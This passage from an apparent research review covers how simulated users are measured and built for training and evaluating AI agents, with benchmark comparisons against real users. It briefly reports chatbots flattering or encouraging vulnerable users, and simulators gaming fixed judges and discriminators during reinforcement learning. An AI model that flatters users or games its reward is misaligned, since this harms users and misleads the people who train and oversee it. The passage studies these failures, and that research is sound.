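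High ratings do not show what happened to users afterwards, and neither OpenAI's account nor the simulated studies include data on this. Williams and colleagues mention two cases from 2023 press reports. In one, a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the other, a man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot. Both chatbots came from companies publicly known to train on some form of user feedback. This is a reason for concern, but two cases can't establish that the training caused the chatbots' behaviour, or that the men would have acted differently without it.

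In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users reported that after noticing sycophancy they stopped having conversations with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks, while another described beginning to accept the sycophancy out of loneliness. These accounts make it plausible that a minority of users is vulnerable, but they aren't enough to determine whether that minority is closer to 2% or 20%.

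## Measuring how closely simulated users resemble real ones

The share of people who reward flattery is only one of the things a simulator can get wrong. Since 2025, several groups have compared simulated users with real ones more broadly, using different kinds of measure:

| What researchers compare | Example | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages | How probable the simulator finds a real user's next message | When users reveal information, and what prompts them to |
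| Behaviour over a conversation | How much a user discloses in the first two turns | Differences between users, if the measure is an average |
| Spread of behaviour over many users | How much real and simulated users overlap when sorted into types | Whether the differences affect an agent's results |
| Ratings | Human and simulated scores for the same conversations | How users behave before they give a score |
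| A fixed agent's success rate | Share of tasks completed with each kind of user | Whether the agent fails for the same reasons |

The standard measure for single messages is *perplexity*. The simulator receives a real conversation up to a user turn, and the researcher records the probability p it assigns to each of the N tokens that the person wrote next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · sum of ln p)

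Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Perplexity is always measured with context from a real conversation, so it can't be used to detect whether a simulator drifts once it is responding to its own earlier messages.

### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose a booking requires four details, and a weak agent never asks for any that are missing. Half of real customers give all four in their first message, and the other half give none. Simulator A's customers always give two, in messages that read as if a person wrote them. Half of Simulator B's customers give all four and half give none, as real customers do, but their messages all read like formal letters.

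| | Real customers | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of details in the first message | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Customers who give all four, two or none | 50%, 0%, 50% | 0%, 100%, 0% | 50%, 0%, 50% |
| A judge can spot the simulated customers | | No | Yes |
| Agent's success rate | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Simulator A matches real customers' wording and average behaviour, but none of its simulated customers behaves like any real one, and the agent always fails with them. Simulator B is easy to tell apart from real customers but gives the right success rate. Simulator B would be better for training here, unless the policy came to depend on its formal phrasing.

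### Telling simulated users from real ones

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers got help from one of nine language models with a maths problem or a document. GPT-4o then simulated the same users. In a version of the Turing test, a language model judge read a real conversation and a simulated one and guessed which was real. With a perfect simulation, the judge should be right 50% of the time. The researchers ran each comparison twice with the order swapped, because such judges can favour one position.

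A score of 50% can also mean that the judge is bad at the task. In this test, GPT-4o was both the simulator and the judge. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) found in *ConvApparel* that language models without special training are often bad at recognising simulated conversations. They instead trained a discriminator on human and simulated conversations.

A trained discriminator can rely on a trivial clue to tell simulated users from real ones. In one comparison on customer-service tasks, 59% of GPT-5-mini's turns contained a long dash, compared with 1.7% of people's turns. A discriminator could identify many simulated users from this punctuation alone, even if it made no difference to the agent.

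### The User-Sim Index

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the behaviour of simulated and real users over whole conversations. Between them, 451 people in the United States played the customer in all 165 tasks of TAU-Bench, with three conversations per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. Then 31 simulators played the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

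They measured four kinds of behaviour: style, how users disclose information, how they handle uncertainty and clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. Each contains several simple counts, such as the share of turns with a polite word. If a count is M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of turns and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. The User-Sim Index averages the four behaviour scores, a score for agreement with people's ratings, and a score for how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match those with real users. This last score is 100 · (1 − calibration error), where the calibration error is the average gap between the two success rates across groups of tasks of similar difficulty.

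| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
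| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the calibration test, with an error equal to that between different groups of people, but failed the style test, where its score was among the lowest.

The individual counts are easier to interpret than the index. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human user identified himself with just a name and postcode, later couldn't say which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o stated in full sentences which details it had and which it lacked, confirmed the order number and refund method together,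 and finished in three turns.

The index can penalise a small difference in a rare behaviour more than a large difference in manner. In a follow-up on 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of turns and GPT-5-mini in 0.0%, which scores 0. Being polite in 44% of turns, compared with 11% for people, scores 40. The index also counts reactions to errors across all user turns, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

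Making a simulated user more like real users on one measure can make it less like them on another. In the same follow-up, Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to disclose information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Politeness fell to 28% of turns, closer to the rate for people, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% rate for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

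### The spread of behaviour across users

The counts in the User-Sim Index are averages, so Simulator A would score perfectly on the number of details it gives. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of behaviour instead. It takes 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and has 24 simulators pursue the same goals.

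A language model describes each user's behaviour, including how they make requests, respond to the assistant and provide context. Another model converts the description into a list of numbers, and a clustering program sorts all the users into 500 types. Let P(c) and Q(c) be the shares of real and simulated users in type c. If M is the average of P and Q, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS = ½ · sum of P(c) ln(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ · sum of Q(c) ln(Q(c)/M(c))

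It ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to ln 2 (about 0.69), when no type contains both real and simulated users. Simulator A would score 0.69.

Two groups of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. The closest on writing was UserLM-8b, a model fine-tuned to write user turns, at 0.411, but its training data came from WildChat and overlaps with the test data. Gemini 3.1 Pro was next at 0.466. On coding, Gemini expressed greetings, thanks and enthusiasm more often than real users did, and wrote terse, businesslike messages less often.

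The result depends heavily on whether the program clusters raw conversations or descriptions of behaviour. In coding conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.427 with the descriptions but 0.042, which looks close to human, with the raw text. Mehri and colleagues explain that raw conversations resemble each other because they share topics and vocabulary. To check that the types were meaningful, they showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two of them from the same type. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

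Part of the gap may come from the assistant rather than the simulated user. The real users in WildChat talked to OpenAI models, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B. People behave differently with different assistants. For example, they correct the assistant less when it makes fewer mistakes. The human baseline doesn't account for this, because both groups of real users come from WildChat.

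The study also compared the simulators with each other, and in 30% of these comparisons the divergence was below 0.10, much less than between any simulator and real users. This weakens cross-simulator tests, since a second prompted model may behave much like the one used in training. Drawing each conversation at random from Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence from real users on coding only slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226.

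### Ratings and user profiles

A simulator that supplies the reward also has to judge conversations as people do. When GPT-5.1 rated the human conversations in Zhou and colleagues' study, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did on a three-point scale. It also rated willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, but rated task success slightly lower.

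Leniency alone does not necessarily harm training. If a simulator adds one point to every rating, the extra point cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Ranking conversations in the same order as people do is more important.

Dou and colleagues had a language model rate the assistant from 1 to 10 after each simulated conversation, as crowd workers had done after the real ones. For maths tutoring, the researchers averaged the ratings for each combination of nine assistants and three difficulty levels. Across these 27 averages, the rank correlation between human and simulated ratings was 0.61 with a basic simulator and 0.77 when the simulator also received a profile of the user. For writing documents, a profile raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.70.

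With only 27 averages, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.89 around the higher maths figure. GRPO also requires ranking single conversations, which is harder than ranking assistants by their averages. Even people disagree about single conversations. In 34 cases, two crowd workers worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant. Their ratings differed by more than one point in 56% of these cases, and in 35% only one of them reached the right answer.

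The profiles may make the simulator look better than it is, because GPT-4o extracted each one from the same real conversation that the simulator then had to match. Each profile included how long the user's messages were and how often the user asked for clarification. A user may ask often because the tutor was confusing, in which case the profile contains a clue to the tutor's quality. Taking profiles from a different conversation with the same person would avoid this.

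RealUserSim, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2026, also builds simulated users from profiles of real ones. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes how a language model extracts each person's demographic details, typical behaviour and example messages from WildChat conversations. When the simulator reproduces a particular conversation, the profile omits the example messages so that the simulator can't copy them. The description of behaviour still comes from that conversation, so omitting the messages removes only the most direct leak. Phan and colleagues also report Zhu and colleagues' finding that handwritten behavioural instructions lead to exaggerated behaviour, and that the degree of exaggeration depends on the model playing the user.

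### Success rates with a fixed agent

If only the simulated user changes, any difference in the agent's success rate comes from the user or from chance. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks of TAU-Bench with four different simulators. The agent completed 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This difference of nearly 9 percentage points is as large as some reported gains from training a policy. They ran each simulator three times, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the benchmark's tasks may have been in Sonnet 4.5's training data.

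The researchers also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria act as the user in 18 of the tasks. To choose these, they ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from none to five. This made the average success rate with the simulated user 50%. The average was almost the same, 50.6%, with American participants who spoke mostly Standard American English, but within the six groups of tasks, success rates with real and simulated users differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points. An agent can therefore have nearly the same overall success rate with real and simulated users while succeeding on different tasks.

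With American participants as a whole, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated user. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks. Their selection method would produce some of this gap by itself. An agent that completes a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing it in all five runs, so repeating the simulation would also have produced some successes. This effect is harder to use as an explanation for the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. The agent succeeded on those only 39.0% of the time with people, though this group also contains only three tasks.

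The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. However, one group was entirely Black and the other entirely White, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between them. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. A simulator that matches one population may therefore still be a poor guide to how an agent will perform with another.

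Telling the simulator where its user came from, by adding a typical name and city, did not reliably reduce the calibration error. The error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria.

Success rates also don't show why conversations fail. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They judged the agent alone responsible for 49% of the failures with simulated users but only 24% of those with people. Users caused most of the other failures with people, for example by misunderstanding the task or carrying out only part of it. A policy trained against the simulator would get too little practice recovering from such mistakes.

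Phan and colleagues found a larger gap with newer models. They report that a fixed GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of TAU-Bench conversations with real users, and in 82.4% to 84.4% when three frontier models played the user. With small pretrained Qwen3.5 models as users, the rate fell to about 48%. Models trained to simulate users all produced success rates within 10.3 points of the rate with real users.

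The human success rate of 63.6% needs checking, however, because Zhou and colleagues reported exactly the same rate with a different agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that result instead of running new trials, some of the gap of about 20 points would come from GPT-5.5 being a better agent. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, where people and simulators used the same agent, the success rate with simulated users was as high as 77.8%. Frontier models probably do make the tasks too easy when they simulate users, but how much easier is less certain.

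A simulator can produce a low success rate without being realistically difficult. All four specialised simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study produced lower success rates than people did, which the researchers attribute to trouble following the task instructions. A simulator could even match the human rate by being too cooperative in some conversations and forgetting its goal in others.

### Reactions to a worse agent

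A simulator used for training also has to react realistically to agents unlike those in its data. Meshi and colleagues at Google designed ConvApparel to test this. In its 4,146 conversations, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with help from one of two agents. One was helpful, but the researchers told the other to be confusing and to misinterpret keywords, and gave it a worse search engine.

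After each conversation, participants reviewed it and recorded how they had felt at every turn. Average frustration was 0.16 with the bad agent and 0.06 with the good one, while average satisfaction was 0.23 and 0.38 respectively. The researchers also have a simulator based on conversations with one agent talk to the other, and check whether its behaviour changes as people's did, a test they call *counterfactual validation*.

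One test paired three simulators with an unfamiliar, deliberately confusing agent. The first simulator was prompted, the second received three similar human conversations as examples, and the third was fine-tuned on a dataset of human conversations. All three differed noticeably from people, but the two that used human data adapted more realistically to the agent. This test is more relevant to reinforcement learning than a comparison on familiar conversations, but a policy might be unusual in other ways, and the test wouldn't necessarily reveal how a simulator responds to a flattering or deceptive agent.

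### Do stronger models make better users?

The studies found that models prompted to act as users are too polite and cooperative. In Seshadri and colleagues' trial, simulated users were polite in 39% of turns and real users in 20%, though both groups wrote messages of similar length. Mehri and colleagues also found simulated users too friendly in coding conversations, as did Dou and colleagues in maths tutoring.

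Studies differ on whether more capable models simulate users more realistically. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of 24 on coding in Mehri and colleagues' study but 16th of 18 commercial models on the User-Sim Index, well behind the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to simulate people, scored almost as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding but ranked last of 31 on the index. Zhou and colleagues found that realism rose reliably with general ability only among OpenAI's models.

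Larger models do not always resemble real users more closely. Mehri and colleagues found that resemblance improved steadily with size in only two families of open models, Gemma and gpt-oss. In the Llama family, a model with 8 billion parameters was closer to real users than a newer one with 70 billion.

The tasks may explain some of the conflict. A TAU-Bench customer has to remember specific facts and conditions, which is difficult for a small model like HumanLM-opinion. In WildChat, the simulator only has to pursue a general goal. The choice of agent is a less likely explanation, because five simulators ranked in much the same order on the index when Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent. But no study has applied both measures to the same conversations, so it is unclear whether the tasks or the measures explain the difference.

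A stronger model can remember the simulated user's goal better and so avoid artificial failures, but it may also explain that goal more clearly than most people would. Developers therefore can't assume that replacing an old simulator with a newer model will make training more realistic.

### Limits of judges and paid participants

The human data also have faults. Zhou and colleagues' participants were pretending to be customers, and people with no money at stake may be more patient than someone whose flight has been cancelled, or less careful about details. Even ConvApparel's participants were not buying anything. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) describes a second version of the dataset, for which paid participants again had to pretend to be shopping for themselves. WildChat's users had real needs, but nobody recorded their goals or whether they were satisfied, so Mehri and colleagues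 relied on goals that GPT-4o inferred from the conversations.

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to discard human conversations in which the participant had not followed the instructions or answered the survey thoughtfully. Of the 51 conversations a researcher had checked, 40 were good, and GPT-5 wrongly rejected 6 of those 40. If it was more likely to judge terse or irritable participants careless, the remaining conversations made people seem more cooperative than they were, and the measured gap between simulated and real users was too small.

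People and automatic checks can also disagree about whether an agent succeeded. In Zhou and colleagues' trial, participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that TAU-Bench's automatic check had marked as failures. The researchers attribute this to the check, which accepts only one final state of the database and has known errors. But the participants couldn't see the database, so some may have believed an agent that was wrong.

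## Building simulated users that behave more like people

Developers train chat models to give complete, well-organised replies, and the models still write this way when prompted to play a user. Real users put less effort into their messages. They leave things out, phrase requests oddly, and add details once they see how the assistant interpreted their first message.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how well prompted models stay in the role of a user. When the assistant said it was unsure about the user's multiple-choice question and asked the user for the answer, GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question 61% of the time. When the assistant offered to help with something else instead, GPT-4o gave up its original request in 29% of cases. It also almost never ended a conversation at the point where the real user had. Its prompt had already asked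 for brief messages, occasional typos and requests spread over several turns.

The researchers conclude that better assistants are worse at simulating users, partly because GPT-4o-mini kept to the user's role and request better than GPT-4o did. Newer models fit this pattern less neatly. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's conversations passed as human 10% of the time, compared with 3% for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. But 10% is still very low, so waiting for more capable assistants is unlikely to solve the problem.

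### Prompting for more varied users

The easiest remedy is a more detailed prompt. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds four patterns of difficult behaviour: asking for services the agent can't provide, digressing, showing impatience and sending incomplete messages. Phan and colleagues note that these users still provide all the information the task requires, so the agent can always succeed. But the designers chose the patterns by hand, and a handwritten instruction to be impatient tends to produce exaggerated impatience.

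Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, search for the instructions automatically. They start with a short program that reads a task and writes several personas for it, each a set of instructions about how to communicate. Simulated users following these personas talk to an agent, a scoring function compares the conversations with real ones, and a language model rewrites the program based on the results. The real conversations include 495 of the customer-service trials that Zhou and colleagues collected.

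The scoring function reduces each conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per turn and the rate of clarifying questions. *Human-likeness* is the probability of being human that a classifier assigns to those numbers. *Coverage* measures how well the personas spread across the range of real users:

coverage = 1 − (A + B) / 2d, or 0 if this is negative

A is the average distance from a real conversation to the nearest simulated one, B is the average distance from a simulated conversation to the nearest real one, and d is the average distance between real conversations.

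For example, suppose half of real users write 5 words per turn and half write 25, so d is about 10. If every persona writes 15 words, A and B are both 10 and coverage is 0, even though the average matches that of real users. If every persona writes 5 words, B is 0 but A is 10, so coverage is 0.5. Coverage is 1 only if some personas write 5 words and the rest write 25.

The table shows results for two sets of tasks. Alignment is the average of the four behaviour scores from the User-Sim Index.

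| Users | Retail: human-likeness | Retail: coverage | Retail: alignment | WildChat: human-likeness | WildChat: coverage | WildChat: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.11 | 0.05 | 35.1 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 37.3 |
| Personas from a single prompt | 0.29 | 0.10 | 37.2 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 33.0 |
| Personas found by search | 0.78 | 0.60 | 76.5 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 49.7 |
| Real users | 0.95 | 0.61 | 87.8 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 81.4 |

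Simply asking for personas barely helped. The search replaced general traits such as "terse" with specific instructions, like answering one requested field at a time. In a blind test on retail conversations, 16 people judged the personas it found to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real users and 46.5% for the default simulator.

The WildChat results show how the method can fail. The classifier rated the searched personas as human as real users, but their alignment was 32 points lower, and their clarification score was slightly worse than the default simulator's. The classifier had learned only to separate real users from the default simulator, so personas could score well just by differing from the default. Chopra and colleagues added the coverage score to prevent this, but it only partly worked on WildChat.

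### Fine-tuning on real users' messages

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Naous and colleagues took conversations from WildChat and trained Llama models to write the human side. If cₜ is the conversation up to and including the assistant's latest reply, uₜ₊₁ the user's next message and I a summary of what the user wants, the loss is

L = −average over conversations of Σ ln P(uₜ₊₁ | I, cₜ)

This is ordinary language-model training with the roles reversed. The assistant's replies serve as context, and the loss is computed only on the user's tokens. The model also learns to produce an end marker after the assistant's last reply, so a conversation with two user messages yields three training examples. The 343,951 conversations yielded about a million examples.

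GPT-4o generated each summary I from the whole conversation. A developer needs the summary to direct the simulator towards a task, but if it includes every detail, the simulator just repeats it. The researchers therefore described the goal in general terms and left the simulator to supply the specifics.

The resulting model, UserLM-8b, reached a perplexity of 7.4 on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, compared with 36.3 for the instruction-tuned Llama of the same size. It kept to the user's role in 94% of the multiple-choice tests. A commercial AI-text detector gave UserLM-8b's messages an average 80% likelihood of being written by a human, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

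When UserLM-8b played the user in 65 programming and mathematics tasks, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The researchers attribute the drop to more realistic conversations, but the simulator also changed the tasks. Compared with the GPT-4o simulator, it more often skipped details that the task didn't require (37.7% vs. 14.6%) and added demands of its own (43.8% vs. 1.1%). In one case it asked for the function to be named "rabbit", and an assistant that complied would fail if the test program called the function by another name.

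It is less clear which model to start from. Naous and colleagues got better perplexity by starting from base models, which have learned only to continue text, than from instruction-tuned ones. But the successor UserLM-2.0 started from an instruction-tuned Llama, and even before reinforcement learning its conversations passed as human more often than UserLM-8b's (68% compared with 50%). The two models also had different training data, so the starting model may not explain the difference.

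### Rewarding a simulator for passing as human

Fine-tuning treats the recorded message as the only right answer, although the same person could have said many other things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead reward any reply that a judge can't tell from the real one. The judge, a large Qwen model, sees the user's earlier messages and two replies to the same conversation, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems more likely to be the human's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

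r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The researchers capped the score at 5 because early runs exploited the judge by producing replies that it rated as more human than the real ones. With the cap, a reply that scores 7 receives the same reward of 0.67 as one that scores 5, so GRPO does not reinforce it more strongly.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on PRISM chats and, separately, on Reddit discussions. In a test with 360 people, each participant saw pairs of replies and tried to pick the one written by the real user. Participants chose the simulated reply in 57% of chat comparisons, up from 49% before reinforcement learning. On Reddit, the figure rose from 41% to 50%. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time, so the chat model slightly overshot, with a margin of error of 5 points. It may have learned to sound the way people expect a human to sound, which the cap was meant to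 prevent.

These tests also evaluate only one reply at a time, always following a real conversation. They don't measure whether the simulator stays convincing when the earlier user messages are its own, or whether it completes a task.

UserLM-2.0 addresses both problems by rewarding whole simulated conversations:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Here, a judge measures coverage as the share of the task's details that the user conveyed. The judge has a full list of details while the simulator gets only a general description, so repeating the description gives low coverage. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the conversation after everything has come up and subtracts 0.2 for ending too soon. If the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, quality is 0, which cancels the whole reward.

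The naturalness reward is 1 if a discriminator, a small model with 395 million parameters, classifies the user's messages as probably real, and 0 otherwise. When the researchers trained the discriminator only once, the simulator learned within 75 steps to get full naturalness reward by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. They therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on an equal mix of the latest and earlier conversations, so that it would also keep detecting exploits the simulator had used before.

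They compared this with other naturalness rewards. A conversation passes as human if it fools at least one of three detectors. For the strict score, a detector trained specifically against the simulator being scored estimates the probability that each conversation is human, and the score is the average of those probabilities.

| Reward for naturalness | Strict score | Passes as human | Valid conversations |
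|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.3 | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| None | 6.6 | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed discriminator | 0.8 | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 5 | 1.0 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Judge's comparison with the real conversation | 1.0 | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Retrained discriminator | 9.4 | 71.8% | 46.2% |

Using a fixed discriminator or a judge to reward naturalness made the simulator less natural than giving it no naturalness reward. Because both stayed fixed during training, the simulator learned to exploit them in ways that made its conversations easier for other detectors to recognise.

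The results for the retrained discriminator are mixed. After reinforcement learning, the pass rate rose, but the strict score fell from 25.3 to 9.4 and a second detector's score fell from 50.7 to 36.1. The pass rate rose because the simulator only has to fool one detector to pass, and the third became easier to fool. Reinforcement learning clearly made the simulator better at conveying tasks but probably made it somewhat easier to recognise, although the researchers describe it as improving task performance without sacrificing naturalness.

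A judge's comparison worked in one study and failed in the other, perhaps because the studies set up the judge and measured success differently. The judge used by Wang and colleagues had a sample of the same person's writing and scored single replies, under a cap. A trained detector can pick up regularities, such as a narrow range of message lengths, that a person comparing two replies would miss. A policy trained for thousands of conversations with one simulator might pick them up too, so detectors are a useful test of simulators built for training.

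### Modelling what users think but don't say

The transcript alone doesn't show whether a user who types "try something different" found the last answer useless or merely not to their taste. *HumanLM* (2026) has a simulator generate states such as the user's opinion or emotion, and rewards it when these match the states expressed in the real reply. The aim is to keep the simulator from copying a user's wording while missing their point.

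This doesn't guarantee natural messages. UserLM-2.0 reports that only 1.4% of the released HumanLM model's conversations passed as human, and that the model used a median of 315 words for each detail it conveyed, compared with 34 for real users. However, the model was trained on opinions and was not built for this task. Wang and colleagues tried a reward adapted from HumanLM's, which scores how closely a reply matches the content of the real one. In their test with people, it worked as well as their own reward on Reddit, but in chat it barely improved on fine-tuning alone.

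Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, give the simulator an explicit opinion of the assistant. Before each message, it writes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instructions, whether to criticise or praise, and a short reason. Writing z for these notes, the simulator learns

P(z, u | c) = P(z | c) · P(u | z, c)

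by ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the 238,636 sets of notes for WildChat conversations, so they are a model's guesses about the users. In the paper's example conversation, one of the supposed private thoughts begins by saying that "the user is reporting" an error, which is an observer's view of a message the user has yet to send.

The notes lowered perplexity at all three model sizes, for example from 3.33 to 3.13 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. But the simulators with notes were slightly worse than plain fine-tuned ones at matching real users' decisions to criticise, because they missed more of the users' complaints. On Dou and colleagues' 909 conversations, which real users had rated, the smallest simulator's ratings correlated with the users' at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. For the largest simulator,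 the correlations were 0.38 and 0.34, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A simulator that rates each reply can also supply the reward. The researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with several versions of a 4-billion-parameter simulator. A judge then checked the assistant's answers to 1,024 separate tasks against detailed checklists.

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Checklist items satisfied | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
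|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 28.8% | |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Prompted | Simulator's ratings | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Fine-tuned without notes | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Fine-tuned with notes | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Fine-tuned with notes | Simulator's ratings | 41.4% | 2.45 |

Almost all of the improvement came from training with a simulator, whichever one was used. The best and worst versions differ by 1.6 points, and the reported variation was measured across repeated answers from one trained model, not across training runs. The reduction in computation is much clearer, but it came from dropping the 14-billion-parameter judge and was just as large with the prompted simulator. The test also used a judge to score single answers, so it couldn't detect whether an assistant had learned to please its user in ways that harm the user.

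*ThoughtTrace* (2026) provides better evidence about thoughts, because real users reported them. It contains 2,155 conversations in which people explained why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. Phan and colleagues used it to train MIMESIS, in three stages:

1. They trained Qwen models on 21.2 million examples of people's messages from 62 collections.
2. They fine-tuned the models on ThoughtTrace, with each user's reported thought placed before the message as private reasoning.
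3. They used GRPO on 24 tasks at once. In 23 of them, taken from the OdysSim project, the model simulates people in settings such as chats and social situations. The last one trains it to show specific difficult behaviours.

To find those behaviours, GPT-5.6 read the ThoughtTrace conversations together with the users' thoughts. It started from 16 categories, marked 862 instances and merged the categories into 13:

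| Behaviour | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Hidden criteria | Judges the answer by a standard they never mentioned |
| Shifting goalposts | Adds or tightens requirements once the assistant has made progress |
| Not clarifying | Ignores a clarifying question or answers only part of it |
| Persistence | Keeps asking for something after learning that it is impossible |
| Blame | Leaves out information and then faults the assistant for not guessing it |
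| Switching | Moves to a new goal before settling the old one |
| Stacking constraints | Rules out the options that the assistant's solution depends on |
| False premise | States something untrue as established fact |
| Vague pressure | Complains or hurries the assistant without saying what is wrong |
| Abandonment | Drops a thread before it is resolved |
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts an earlier statement without noticing |
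| Overloading | Packs many requests into one message |
| Belittling | Uses insulting or entitled language |

Hidden criteria made up 41% of the cases counted, far more than any other behaviour. This supports using reported thoughts, since the transcript may show no sign of a standard that the user never mentions.

During training, the simulator plays customers in support scenarios, with one of the 13 behaviours in two-thirds of them and none in the rest. This makes difficult users more common than they were in the data. The data had 862 instances of the behaviours in 2,155 conversations, so at most 40% of the conversations contained one. The reward is the weighted sum described earlier, halved if the simulated customer describes the behaviour instead of showing it.

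MIMESIS, a 9-billion-parameter model, scored 94.0 on RealUserSim's measure of fidelity to real conversations, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. On the broader SOUL-Index, it led by only 65.7 to 64.9, and its training had included tasks from the same suite. The most useful result for training agents is that it made TAU-Bench tasks about as hard as real users did. Its calibration error there was 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5 and 0.081 between groups of people. However, its style was slightly less human than GPT-5.5's.

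### Realism against control

A simulated user for reinforcement learning also has to pursue the task that the reward measures. Suppose a careful policy completes 80% of tasks and a careless one 60% when the user mentions every requirement, and both always fail when the user leaves one out. If the simulated user mentions everything in only half of the conversations, the scores drop to 40% and 30%. The careful policy still scores higher, but telling the two apart with the same confidence takes about 4.5 times as many conversations.

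Added demands are worse because they can make a better policy score lower than a worse one. If a simulated user asks for a function called "rabbit" but the test requires the original name, the policy that ignores the user gets the reward. Training on many such conversations would teach the policy to ignore users' requests.

Prompted and fine-tuned models have opposite weaknesses. In the UserLM-2.0 tests, the prompted GPT-5.6 Sol conveyed 80% of the task's details but seldom passed as human, while the fine-tuned UserLM-8b passed half the time but conveyed only 64%. A conversation counted as valid if it passed the basic quality checks, ended explicitly, conveyed at least 80% of the details and passed as human. This was true of 7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conversations, 13% of UserLM-8b's and 46% of UserLM-2.0's. For tasks with seven details, UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 13%, compared with 82% for real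 users.

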